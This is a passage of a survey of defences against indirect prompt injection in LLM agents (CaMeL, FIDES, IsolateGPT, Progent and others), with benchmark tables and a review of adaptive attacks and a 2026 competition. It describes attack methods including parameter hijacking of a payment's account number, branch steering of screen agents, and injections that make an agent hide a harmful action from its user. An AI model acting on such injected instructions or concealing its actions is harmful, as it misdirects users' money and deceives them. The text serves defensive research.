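The AuthorityFlow defence divides each tool result into parts and determines which facts each part may establish for the user's task. For instance, a review may be allowed to help identify a restaurant but not to set the location of a meeting. AuthorityFlow fixes these permissions before it examines any arguments. It then traces each argument to the text that supports it, and checks whether the text supports the value and whether that text is allowed to decide it. Models carry out parts of this process, so the final decision is less predictable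 than ROPE's.

The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B in percent. In the last row, the software also proposes a corrected argument, which must pass the same check.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 3.5 | 93.1 |
| Spotlighting | 92.4 | 25.7 | 69.4 |
| MELON | 86.8 | 2.8 | 79.2 |
| AttriGuard | 86.1 | 14.6 | 73.6 |
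| DRIFT | 86.1 | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| CaMeL with policies | 43.8 | 29.2 | 0.7 |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.6 | 27.1 | 9.0 |
| AuthorityFlow with correction | 84.7 | 58.3 | 9.0 |

These results are the best evidence so far that defences against injected actions work poorly against injected arguments. MELON and AttriGuard stop nearly all or most attacks on AgentDojo but let about three-quarters through here. DRIFT does better, probably because of its argument checklist, but a checklist can't contain a value the user never gave. CaMeL, which labels data by origin and requires a much larger change to the agent, lets almost no attacks through but completes fewer than half the ordinary tasks. The defences ranked similarly with GPT-4o, where AuthorityFlow reduced the attack success rate from 57.6 to 5.6 percent.

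### Limits in commercial agents

AI companies have also built fixed limits into their products. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. Paying the December bill requires all three if an outsider could have edited the file, so a person would have to approve the payment.

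In December 2025, Google described a design for agents in Chrome that limits each agent to reading and acting on websites relevant to its task. The component that selects these sites receives no untrusted web content. A separate model compares each proposed action with the user's goal, using a description of the action rather than the web content itself. Chrome also prompts the user for confirmation before the agent makes a payment or sends a message.

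OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026 as an optional setting for people who face a high risk of attack. It disables or restricts features that an attacker could use to extract private data. For example, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it can't send data to a website by requesting a page. Such restrictions need no task-specific rules, but they remove useful features from every task and aren't designed to check whether a payment goes to the right account.

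### Incomplete rules and tired users

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people easily make mistakes writing them. Rules on tool calls also don't stop the agent from making false statements in its answer, such as recommending the attacker's hotel.

Rules written in advance can't fully cover some requests. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The model can't determine which actions to permit without reading the email, but if it reads the email, it may write rules that suit an attacker. ROPE can help if the platform can prove that the manager sent the email, but someone still has to decide how much authority the manager should have over the user's accounts.

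Most of these systems ask the user when the rules don't settle a case. Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that people tire of frequent confirmation requests and then grant more permissions than they should, as they do with phone apps. They expect rules written for each task to reduce the problem but haven't tested this with users. Shi and colleagues found that only 6 percent of Progent's updates were expansions that needed approval, which suggests that interruptions can be infrequent.

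The main experiments don't show how ordinary users would respond to approval requests. Progent's default tests assume a user who approves every expansion of permissions, and DRIFT's assume one who refuses every request. Progent's manual test assumes someone with strong security awareness. Real users probably fall somewhere in between, and their attention may decline after the first few requests.

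Whether users catch a bad payment also depends on what the software shows them. If it asks whether to pay 98.70 to an account number from the December bill, the user can check the amount but probably won't recognise the account number. A warning that the account differs from the one used for last month's bill would give them a reason to stop.

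## Designs that keep untrusted text away from planning

A permission rule stops a bad call after the agent has proposed it. Developers can also keep outside text from reaching the model that proposes calls. This planning model receives only the user's request and other trusted text, so an instruction planted in a web page or a bill can't add a call to its plan.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

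In the simplest of these designs, the agent chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the plan-then-execute pattern. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe, and the software runs only those two. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, whose address is already in the plan. But it can change the body of the email, which the agent writes after reading the calendar.

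IPIGuard, a 2025 defence, also commits the agent to a fixed sequence of actions before it encounters untrusted data, according to *Learning to Inject* (2026).

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to assistants that run apps from many developers. Normally, all the apps share one model and one context, so a ride-sharing app could include an instruction for the model to add a few dollars to a rival's fares. In IsolateGPT, a central component called the hub selects the apps needed for a request, using only the request, the earlier conversation and the apps' descriptions. Each app then runs separately, with its own LLM and memory.

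An app that needs something from another app must ask through the hub, in a fixed format. Ordinary code passes the message on, and the user must approve it unless an earlier permission covers it. If the hub's plan didn't include the other app, the user also sees a warning. Wu and colleagues found that IsolateGPT could do everything an unprotected system could on their test requests, and added less than 30 percent to the running time for three-quarters of those requests.

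IsolateGPT isn't designed to prevent attacks within a single app. A hostile email can still hijack the email app, and isolation only limits how far the attack spreads. In the December bill example, the file app could pass a false account number to the banking app. A message between these two apps would be normal for this task, so the hub would have no reason to warn the user.

### Writing the plan as a program

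A fixed list of calls is too rigid for many requests. If a user asks an assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the number of emails depends on what the assistant finds in the mailbox. A program can handle this with a loop and can also include conditions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the version that uses a program "code-then-execute".

Unlike a list of tool names, a program also specifies which earlier results each call uses, so other software can trace an account number from its source file to the payment that uses it.

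Ordinary code is bad at finding an account number in a bill with an unknown layout. A language model can do this easily, but it has to read the bill, which is untrusted text.

### The dual-LLM pattern

The usual solution is to give the reading to a second model that has no tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that plans and a quarantined model that reads, connected by ordinary software called the controller. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

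1. The planning model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email but doesn't show it to the planning model.
3. The planning model requests a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The planning model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller inserts the text.

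The planning model receives only the variable names. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories. Ordinary code can then check the answer and pass it to the planning model. As he warned, letting other untrusted text through by mistake undoes the protection, so the isolation must also cover side paths such as error messages. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

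The pattern also has a security flaw, which the developers of CaMeL pointed out two years later. Willison (2025) repeats their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, but the quarantined model does, and an instruction in them can make it return the attacker's address. The controller then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. The December bill with a changed account number would get through by the same method, called parameter hijacking.

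### Labels that follow the data

Preventing this requires a record of where each value came from. Information-flow control labels data by origin or secrecy, keeps the labels attached as software combines or copies the data, and uses them to decide which actions to allow. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents through a system called FIDES.

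Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a value that depends on any untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If a value combines x and y, then

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Only people who may read both sources may read a result that combines them. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two.

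Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. One rule allows an action with serious consequences only if both the decision to call the tool and the arguments are trusted. A looser version for messages requires a trusted decision and recipient but allows untrusted text in the body. Another rule allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

An LLM can use anything in its context, so FIDES gives each output the combined labels of everything in that context. For an ordinary agent, one untrusted email makes every later decision untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the dual-LLM pattern as a way to keep the planner's context from becoming too restricted this way.

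FIDES hides only the untrusted parts of a tool's result from the planner. If a tool returns an email with a trusted date and an untrusted body, the planner receives the date and a variable name in place of the body. The planner can pass this variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract information from it. It can also load the hidden text into its context, but the context then becomes untrusted and the rules block more of its tool calls.

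Costa and colleagues also label data by type, because a yes-or-no answer can carry much less information than free text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model first checks whether there is a request, and the planner reads its yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could cause a false "yes" but couldn't tell the planner to do anything else. The policy has to permit this use of an untrusted answer, so the developer must decide how much influence outsiders may have.

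### What the labels cost in utility

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the typed answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last row shows how many tasks are data-dependent, meaning the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
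| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Data-dependent tasks | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

FIDES completes an average of 50 percent of tasks over the four environments, compared with 42 percent for an ordinary agent under the same rules. The paper's introduction describes this difference as completing 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner. An ordinary agent without rules averages 84 percent, so the protection still greatly reduces utility.

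Some of the loss comes from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. In travel, where many tools remain available after the agent has read untrusted data, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with rules. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks instead of 41 percent. The banking losses are harder to avoid because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the rules block the transaction, as Costa and colleagues intended.

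FIDES's rules stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues considered genuine, while 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three successes against FIDES. When the researchers inspected such cases, they found blocked calls that the benchmark had scored as successes, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that only altered some text. A user might well object to altered text, so the researchers' count of zero covers only violations of the chosen policy.

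Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so an attack could never arrive in a field they had wrongly trusted. A real developer wouldn't know in advance which fields attacks would use.

FIDES formally guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves directly into a tool call but not what an outsider can infer from the choice of calls. For example, if an agent visits a website only when a private email mentions redundancies, the website's owner learns something about the email even though no text from it leaves the system. Costa and colleagues argue that a stricter guarantee would forbid almost any visible action after the agent has read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because leaks through the choice of calls can then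 be efficient.

### CaMeL and the December bill

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines a plan written as code, a quarantined model and labels. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The planning model reads the user's request and writes the whole program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

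For the December bill, the program could look like this:

```python
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
details = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Find the account number and the amount due in: {bill}",
    output_schema=PaymentDetails
)
send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The planning model writes all of this before anything opens the file. PaymentDetails defines the answer's type, here an account number and an amount. The quarantined model must answer in that form, and the interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.

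The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record its sources and who may read it. When the program computes one value from another, the labels carry over:

| Value | Source label |
|---|---|
| "bill-december-2023.txt" | from user |
| bill | from file |
| details.account | from file |
| details.amount | from file |

The account number keeps the label "from file" even though the quarantined model produced it, because that model read the file to find it.

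Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that receive the call, its arguments and their labels, and return a decision to allow or deny it. A simplified policy for payments could be:

```python
def send_money_policy(recipient, amount):
    if recipient.sources <= {"user", "bank records"}:
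        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The recipient comes from a file")
```

The symbol <= tests whether every source of the recipient is in the permitted set. The file isn't in that set, so the policy denies the payment. The developer can have the software ask the user instead of stopping.

An attacker who adds an instruction to make a second payment cannot trigger one, because the program contains only one call to send_money. The instruction may influence the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and can only fill in the two fields.

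If the attacker changes the account number instead, the program is still correct, so the policy has to stop the payment. The policy checks the account number's label and doesn't judge whether the text looks suspicious. It also blocks payment of a legitimate bill, because a genuine account number has the same label.

As with ROPE, the payment can go through if the account number comes from the bank's records. An attacker could still inflate the amount in the file, so the policy should also limit the amount, as a hand-written permission rule would. If the program looks up the account using the supplier's name on the bill, the choice of account depends on the file, and the label should reflect this.

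The label for permitted readers protects secrets. If only employees may read the document in the example with Bob, a policy can block sending it to an outside address, even when the user typed that address.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which calls the program may run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches. Separating the two models provides control-flow integrity, while data-flow security depends on the labels and policies.

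For CaMeL, this means that untrusted text can't add an instruction to the program, and that no tool call runs if its policy forbids it. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The user's request and the system prompt are trustworthy. If a user pastes hostile text into the request, the planning model reads it.
- Nothing else that reaches the planning model comes from an attacker.
- The interpreter works correctly, and tools give their results the right labels. CaMeL trusts the output of some tools, so an attacker who can write to one of those has a way in.
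- The policies forbid what the user wants to prevent.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the quarantined model's answers are true. An instruction in an email can still make that model produce a false summary, which the user may act on. The planning model can also misunderstand an honest request and write the wrong program, and only a policy might catch the mistake.

Security policies can be difficult to write. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain them, and that user fatigue is also a problem. Willison says he finds such policies hard to think through even after two decades of work on application security.

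### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", but that prompt injection is not fully solved. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) summarises the results as substantially better security than tool filtering, spotlighting and repeating the user's request, with a comparatively modest loss of utility.

AgentDojo suits CaMeL well because its attacks mostly request an extra action, which a finished program excludes, and its tasks need only short programs. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and five tool calls. The loss is much larger when the right argument must come from untrusted text, as in the FactAuthBench tests.

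CaMeL's planning model writes a program instead of choosing each action, which saves tokens, but the program must call the quarantined model whenever it needs to interpret untrusted text. CaMeL's developers suggest using a smaller, cheaper model for this work because extracting data is easier than planning. That model could run on the user's computer, in which case the company hosting the planning model would see the request but not the contents of the user's files.

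### Checking the whole program in advance

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step, after all the earlier steps have run. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. The program might analyse an alert at length before CaMeL stops it from disconnecting a computer without approval.

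Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before any tool runs:

1. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of all the points the program can reach and the possible steps between them.
2. It labels each point with the tool called there and the origin of the arguments.
3. A model checker, which is a program that searches for rule violations in such a map, tests every path against rules in temporal logic.
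4. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and revises the program.

One of the rules that Nikolaou and colleagues give would apply directly to the December bill:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. The program above breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT would reject it before the agent opened the bill. The planning model could revise the program to take the recipient from trusted records, but the amount would still come from the file. A household that wanted its agent to pay bills would need a looser rule for amounts.

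The rules can also require that every open security ticket eventually gets closed, which checks on individual calls can't express naturally. But the map doesn't record how many times a loop repeats, so CaMeLoT may reject a safe program. It also can't include values that exist only when the program runs, so CaMeL's ordinary checks still handle rules about specific amounts or readers.

Other researchers have adapted the approach to different kinds of agents. *SPA* (2026) combines advance planning with information-flow control for agents that persist from one request to the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to systems where an injection can pass between agents.

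### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL seems unsuitable for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, because its planning model can't see the screen and the next click usually depends on what is there.

Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a program with a branch for each situation it predicts. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined call checks the description against a condition in the program, such as "Is a cookie banner visible?", and returns yes or no. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. The planning model never sees the screen, so instructions on a web page can't reach it.

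These programs were much longer than those for AgentDojo. They averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run didn't use. The detailed planning instructions raised the share of tasks solved from 18 to 58 percent, in a test of 60 tasks with three attempts each.

According to the paper's abstract, the design retains up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models and improves smaller open models by up to 19 percent. Both results come from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and depend on counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. With the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28 percent of its 109 tasks on the first attempt and 57 percent within five. UI-TARS, a small open model, apparently solved 60 of the 339 automatically scored tasks without the defence. With it, the model solved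 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three, so the gain seems to come from the extra attempts.

Foerster and colleagues describe their scores for several attempts as an upper bound, because a user would need a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Repeated attempts are also unsuitable for tasks such as payments, where a failed attempt may already have sent the money.

The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES solved a similar number of tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history. Writing the program once therefore uses far fewer tokens when a task has many steps.

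Security was weaker than in text-based agents because CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks, so Foerster and colleagues left them out. A policy can check for a call to send_money, but a click at certain coordinates could confirm a payment or close a window. The design is open to an attack they call branch steering, in which someone who controls part of a web page misleads the quarantined model about what is on the screen. The program then takes the wrong branch and, for example, opens a malicious website. They tried comparing the model's answers with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the answers, but attacks designed against these checks still succeeded.

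Even then, the attacker can only use actions that the program already contains. According to Foerster and colleagues, an attacker would need several coordinated deceptions to steer a specific task such as transferring funds, while common routines are easier targets.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Critics of these designs mostly object to the loss of flexibility. *Learning to Inject* argues that architectures such as CaMeL and IPIGuard sacrifice what makes LLM agents useful in practice. A database assistant, for example, normally looks at the results of a query and runs another if something is missing. If the planning model can't see the results, it can't judge whether they answer the user's question.

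Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to aim for a fully general agent. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs, with only the freedom each job needs. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects.

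"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes several designs that are more restrictive than CaMeL but much easier to build. A customer-service agent can choose from a fixed set of actions without reading the results, which makes it immune to injections in them. An agent that collects invoices can have a separate LLM examine each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An injection can then get its own file wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the other files are treated. Another design deletes the user's message from the context once it has served its purpose, which helps when the user is the attacker. For instance, if a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote, the request is gone by the time the chatbot writes its reply, so the customer can't use it to talk the chatbot into a discount.

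Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little utility, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo supports this, as only 5 percent of the workspace tasks, which include email and calendars, were data-dependent. But more than 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks were data-dependent, so the argument doesn't extend to every kind of assistant.

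Foerster and colleagues argue that many tasks only appear to depend on what the agent reads, because a good planner can write a branch in advance for each likely situation. Their single-attempt results suggest that current planners often can't do this. They expect the method to improve as models get better at planning, which is plausible given the differences between the planners they tested. GPT-5 solved the most tasks, 12 of 17, while weaker planners often left out branches they needed.

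Another way to recover flexibility is to restrict an agent's tool calls only after it reads untrusted data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent can have tools, unlike Willison's quarantined model, but it can no longer make certain calls once it has read such data. It could look up several trusted records and adapt its search as it goes, but it would face the same restrictions as any other agent once it opened a stranger's email.

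*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much each source influenced an output. This could prevent one harmless sentence from making a whole context untrusted. But the strict guarantee would then depend on how accurate the estimates were and how much influence the policy allowed.

None of these replies fully covers a task whose steps are written in the untrusted text, such as following a setup guide from a website. The planning model has to read the guide to know what the task requires, and a model that writes permission rules in advance has the same problem. A quarantined model could choose steps from a list the developer approved in advance, but the agent could then follow only guides whose steps were on the list. For any other guide, someone has to decide whether to trust its author.

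## How the defences perform under common tests and determined attackers

Published scores cannot be used to rank these defences, because the papers measured different things. The Jatmo and StruQ papers examined the model's text output and mostly counted an attack as successful if the model printed a particular word. A model that never prints "HACKED" could still send money to the wrong account. ShieldAgent's main result is that it correctly labelled about 91 percent of recorded web-agent runs, a figure that cannot be converted into an attack success rate for payments. The CaMeL paper had an agent carry out tasks in AgentDojo and checked what it had done.

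Papers that use the same benchmark can still be hard to compare. Across studies, GPT-4o with no defence completed from 69 to 83 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and many defences change utility by less than this 14-point gap. A fair comparison has to use the same model, software and attacks for every defence.

### One model and three benchmarks

Ji and colleagues published a comparison of defences in November 2025. They ran most of the defences on the same version of GPT-4o and attacked them with AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, using eleven attack wordings in total. They also ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks to measure utility, token use and time.

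| Defence | Attack success, all three benchmarks (%) | Attack success, AgentDojo only (%) | AgentDojo tasks completed (%) | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.69 | 15.62 | 80.41 | 8,020 | 5.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | 9.13 | 1.74 | 77.32 | 16,438 | 14.0 |
| Tool filter | 4.59 | 2.39 | 70.10 | 5,251 | 4.3 |
| IsolateGPT | 0.12 | 0.52 | 37.11 | 4,358 | 13.4 |
| CaMeL | 4.81 | 1.21 | 59.79 | 5,083 | 17.3 |
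| Task Shield | 0.43 | 0.94 | 83.51 | 501,294 | 17.2 |
| MELON | 2.67 | 0.24 | 72.07 | 53,338 | 13.8 |
| Progent, hand-written rules | 0.00 | 0.00 | 72.17 | 8,272 | 4.0 |
| Progent, model-written rules | 4.63 | 2.72 | 77.32 | 9,165 | 16.4 |

Every defence stopped most of the attacks that worked on the undefended agent, but none did well on every measure. Progent with hand-written rules stopped every attack and added no time, but the agent completed eight fewer tasks. IsolateGPT stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed only 36 of the 97 tasks. Some of its security may come from the agent giving up early and therefore reading less hostile text.

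With only 97 tasks, small differences in utility mean little. Task Shield completed three more tasks than the undefended agent, and AlignmentCheck completed three fewer. CaMeL completed 20 fewer, a difference too large to be noise. It lost nine tasks in travel, seven in Slack, three in banking and one in the workspace environment. The workspace result fits Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' expectation that an email and calendar assistant would lose little from a fixed plan.

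The travel result is harder to explain this way, because few travel tasks need a plan that depends on what the agent reads. The cause may be GPT-4o's difficulty with variables, which also lowered FIDES's score on travel tasks. If so, a newer model's score might drop less with CaMeL.

The averages in the first column mostly reflect Agent Security Bench, which supplied about 63 percent of the attack runs. CaMeL's average of 4.81 percent, for example, combines 7.15 percent on that benchmark with 1.21 percent on AgentDojo and zero on InjecAgent. InjecAgent had little effect on the comparison because its attacks succeeded less than 3 percent of the time even against the undefended agent. The AgentDojo column is the better guide because Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in Agent Security Bench. CaMeL did better than the tool filter on AgentDojo, but slightly worse in the overall average.

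Task Shield's reported figure of about 500,000 tokens per task, compared with 8,000 for the undefended agent, looks doubtful. In banking, Task Shield reportedly used 766,000 tokens per task and took 4.2 seconds, while the undefended agent used 3,200 tokens and took 2.7 seconds. A model could hardly process another 760,000 tokens in a second and a half. The reported figures also rise steadily in the order in which the paper lists the environments, from 173,000 for workspace to 831,000 for Slack, as they would if the software never reset its token count. Task Shield's checks do use extra tokens, but the true figure may be far lower than reported.

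Ji and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they tested Meta SecAlign's adapter on Llama-3.1-8B. The adapter reduced the average attack success rate from 45.9 to 11.8 percent. The agent completed 28 tasks without the adapter and 29 with it, but the model was too weak for the adapter to reduce its utility much.

### How far the comparison goes

Ji and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then repeated the security tests on DeepSeek-V3 with the strongest attack wording from each benchmark to see whether their results depended on the model. They conclude that the trends stayed the same. This is true for Progent and IsolateGPT, but other defences changed rank. Task Shield let through 11 percent of these attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 2 percent on GPT-4o. The tool filter's average fell below 1 percent, lower than the averages for CaMeL and Task Shield. A defence that relies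 on a model's judgement may work well with one model and badly with another, so developers should test it with the model they plan to use.

The version of CaMeL in the table also ran without its policies, because Ji and colleagues switched off everything that a person would have to configure. With policies, it would probably have stopped more attacks and completed fewer tasks, which fits its results on FactAuthBench.

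Progent had the opposite advantage, since its perfect score comes from rules handwritten by people who knew the tasks in advance. The row for model-written rules better indicates how Progent would perform in a general assistant, whose users may ask for anything.

All the attacks in the table were static. The table is therefore most useful for comparing how much each defence reduces an agent's usefulness, because attack success rates depend much more on the attacker than that reduction does.

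### Why static attacks make defences look stronger

A static test measures how well a defence handles published attacks, which its developers may have seen, trained on or written rules for. For example, SPILLWAY has a rule about AgentDojo's tags, which an attacker can leave out. Model developers also train new models to ignore familiar wordings, so a benchmark gets easier over time even if nobody improves the defence.

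In security, the attacker chooses the cases a defence faces. In most other areas of machine learning, a system that works only on familiar cases is still of some use, because many future cases will be familiar. But if a security filter catches 99 of 100 known attack wordings, an attacker who can try all of them will use the one that works, and a more patient attacker will write another.

Ji and colleagues defend static tests by arguing that real attackers usually have little computing power and don't know which defence they face, so they are most likely to use ready-made texts. This reasonably describes someone who puts the same hostile sentence on a thousand web pages. It fits less well when the target is valuable, or when the defence is published and anyone can download it to practise on. One skilled person can also develop an attack that many unskilled people then copy.

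Ji and colleagues themselves think that static results probably overestimate robustness. Besides their adaptive attacks on Task Shield and MELON, they designed adaptive attacks for IsolateGPT, the tool filter, CaMeL and AlignmentCheck. These succeeded two to four times as often as the static versions, but always in under 4 percent of cases. Ji and colleagues describe the attacks as simple demonstrations that they had not tried to optimise, so stronger attacks might succeed more often.

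In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) overcame all twelve published defences they examined by using adaptive attacks. Success rates were above 90 percent against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Ten of the twelve defences protect against prompt injection, and the other two protect mainly against jailbreaks. The table classifies the ten by the kinds of defence described so far.

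| Kind of defence | Included in the study | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | StruQ, Meta SecAlign | Jatmo |
| Marking text or repeating the request | Spotlighting, repeating the user's request | – |
| Detecting or cleaning | Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor, DataSentinel | PromptArmor, PromptSleuth, the Sanitizer |
| Checking tool calls against the request | MELON | Task Shield, AlignmentCheck, AttriGuard, AgentSentry |
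| Checking actions against written policy | – | GuardAgent, ShieldAgent |
| Permission rules | – | Progent, Conseca, DRIFT, ROPE |
| Isolating the planning model | – | IsolateGPT, FIDES, CaMeL |

All ten defences depend on a model to resist an injection, recognise it or reveal it through its behaviour. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on such defences alone, but it offers no direct evidence about permission rules or isolated planning, where ordinary code makes the final decision and rewording an attack doesn't change the rule.

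Defences that the study didn't test might also have failed. Task Shield and ShieldAgent also depend on a model's judgement, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues' stronger attacks often succeeded against PromptArmor. Permission rules and isolated planning have different weaknesses, such as a missing rule or a wrong label, and an attacker who looks for these may find one.

Both studies tested MELON. Ji and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against it only 4.5 percent of the time, so their low success rates against the other defences are weak evidence of how those defences would perform against a more persistent attacker.

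### Adaptive evaluation as a standard

Nasr and colleagues point out that the same problem arose earlier in research on image classifiers. Defences published at leading conferences kept failing against variants of known attacks, until the field came to expect every new defence to be tested against attacks designed for it. Research on language models then largely went back to testing with fixed lists of attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

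Their proposed standard is close to that of computer security. The evaluator assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. A defence may rely on an attack needing too much computation, as encryption does, but the amount must be beyond anyone's reach, and a day's work for a cluster of graphics processors is not enough.

They also recommend human testers, who still find attacks that automated methods miss. They checked their own successful attacks by hand because automated graders make mistakes. Researchers who propose a defence should first try to defeat it themselves, since they know it best. They should then publish the code and make it easy for others to try.

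Even a thorough evaluation can show only that capable people tried hard to defeat a defence and failed, which doesn't prove that the defence is secure. A report of zero successful attacks is therefore stronger evidence the harder the attackers tried. A paper that reports such a result should describe who attacked the defence, what they knew and how long they tried.

Adapting attacks to each defence makes defences harder to compare. Nasr and colleagues chose a suitable attack for each defence and mostly followed the test in its original paper, and they warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable. Running the same static test on every defence gives comparable results, but they are more optimistic than adaptive tests would show. A competition can partly avoid this problem by having many people attack a set of models in the same scenarios.

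### The 2026 public competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a large competition of this kind with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several AI companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

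The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or home automation, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

An attack usually succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. In most scenarios, code checked the action and a language model judged the answer. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline. Earlier benchmarks had not required this concealment, which matters in practice because few people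 read an agent's full record of tool calls.

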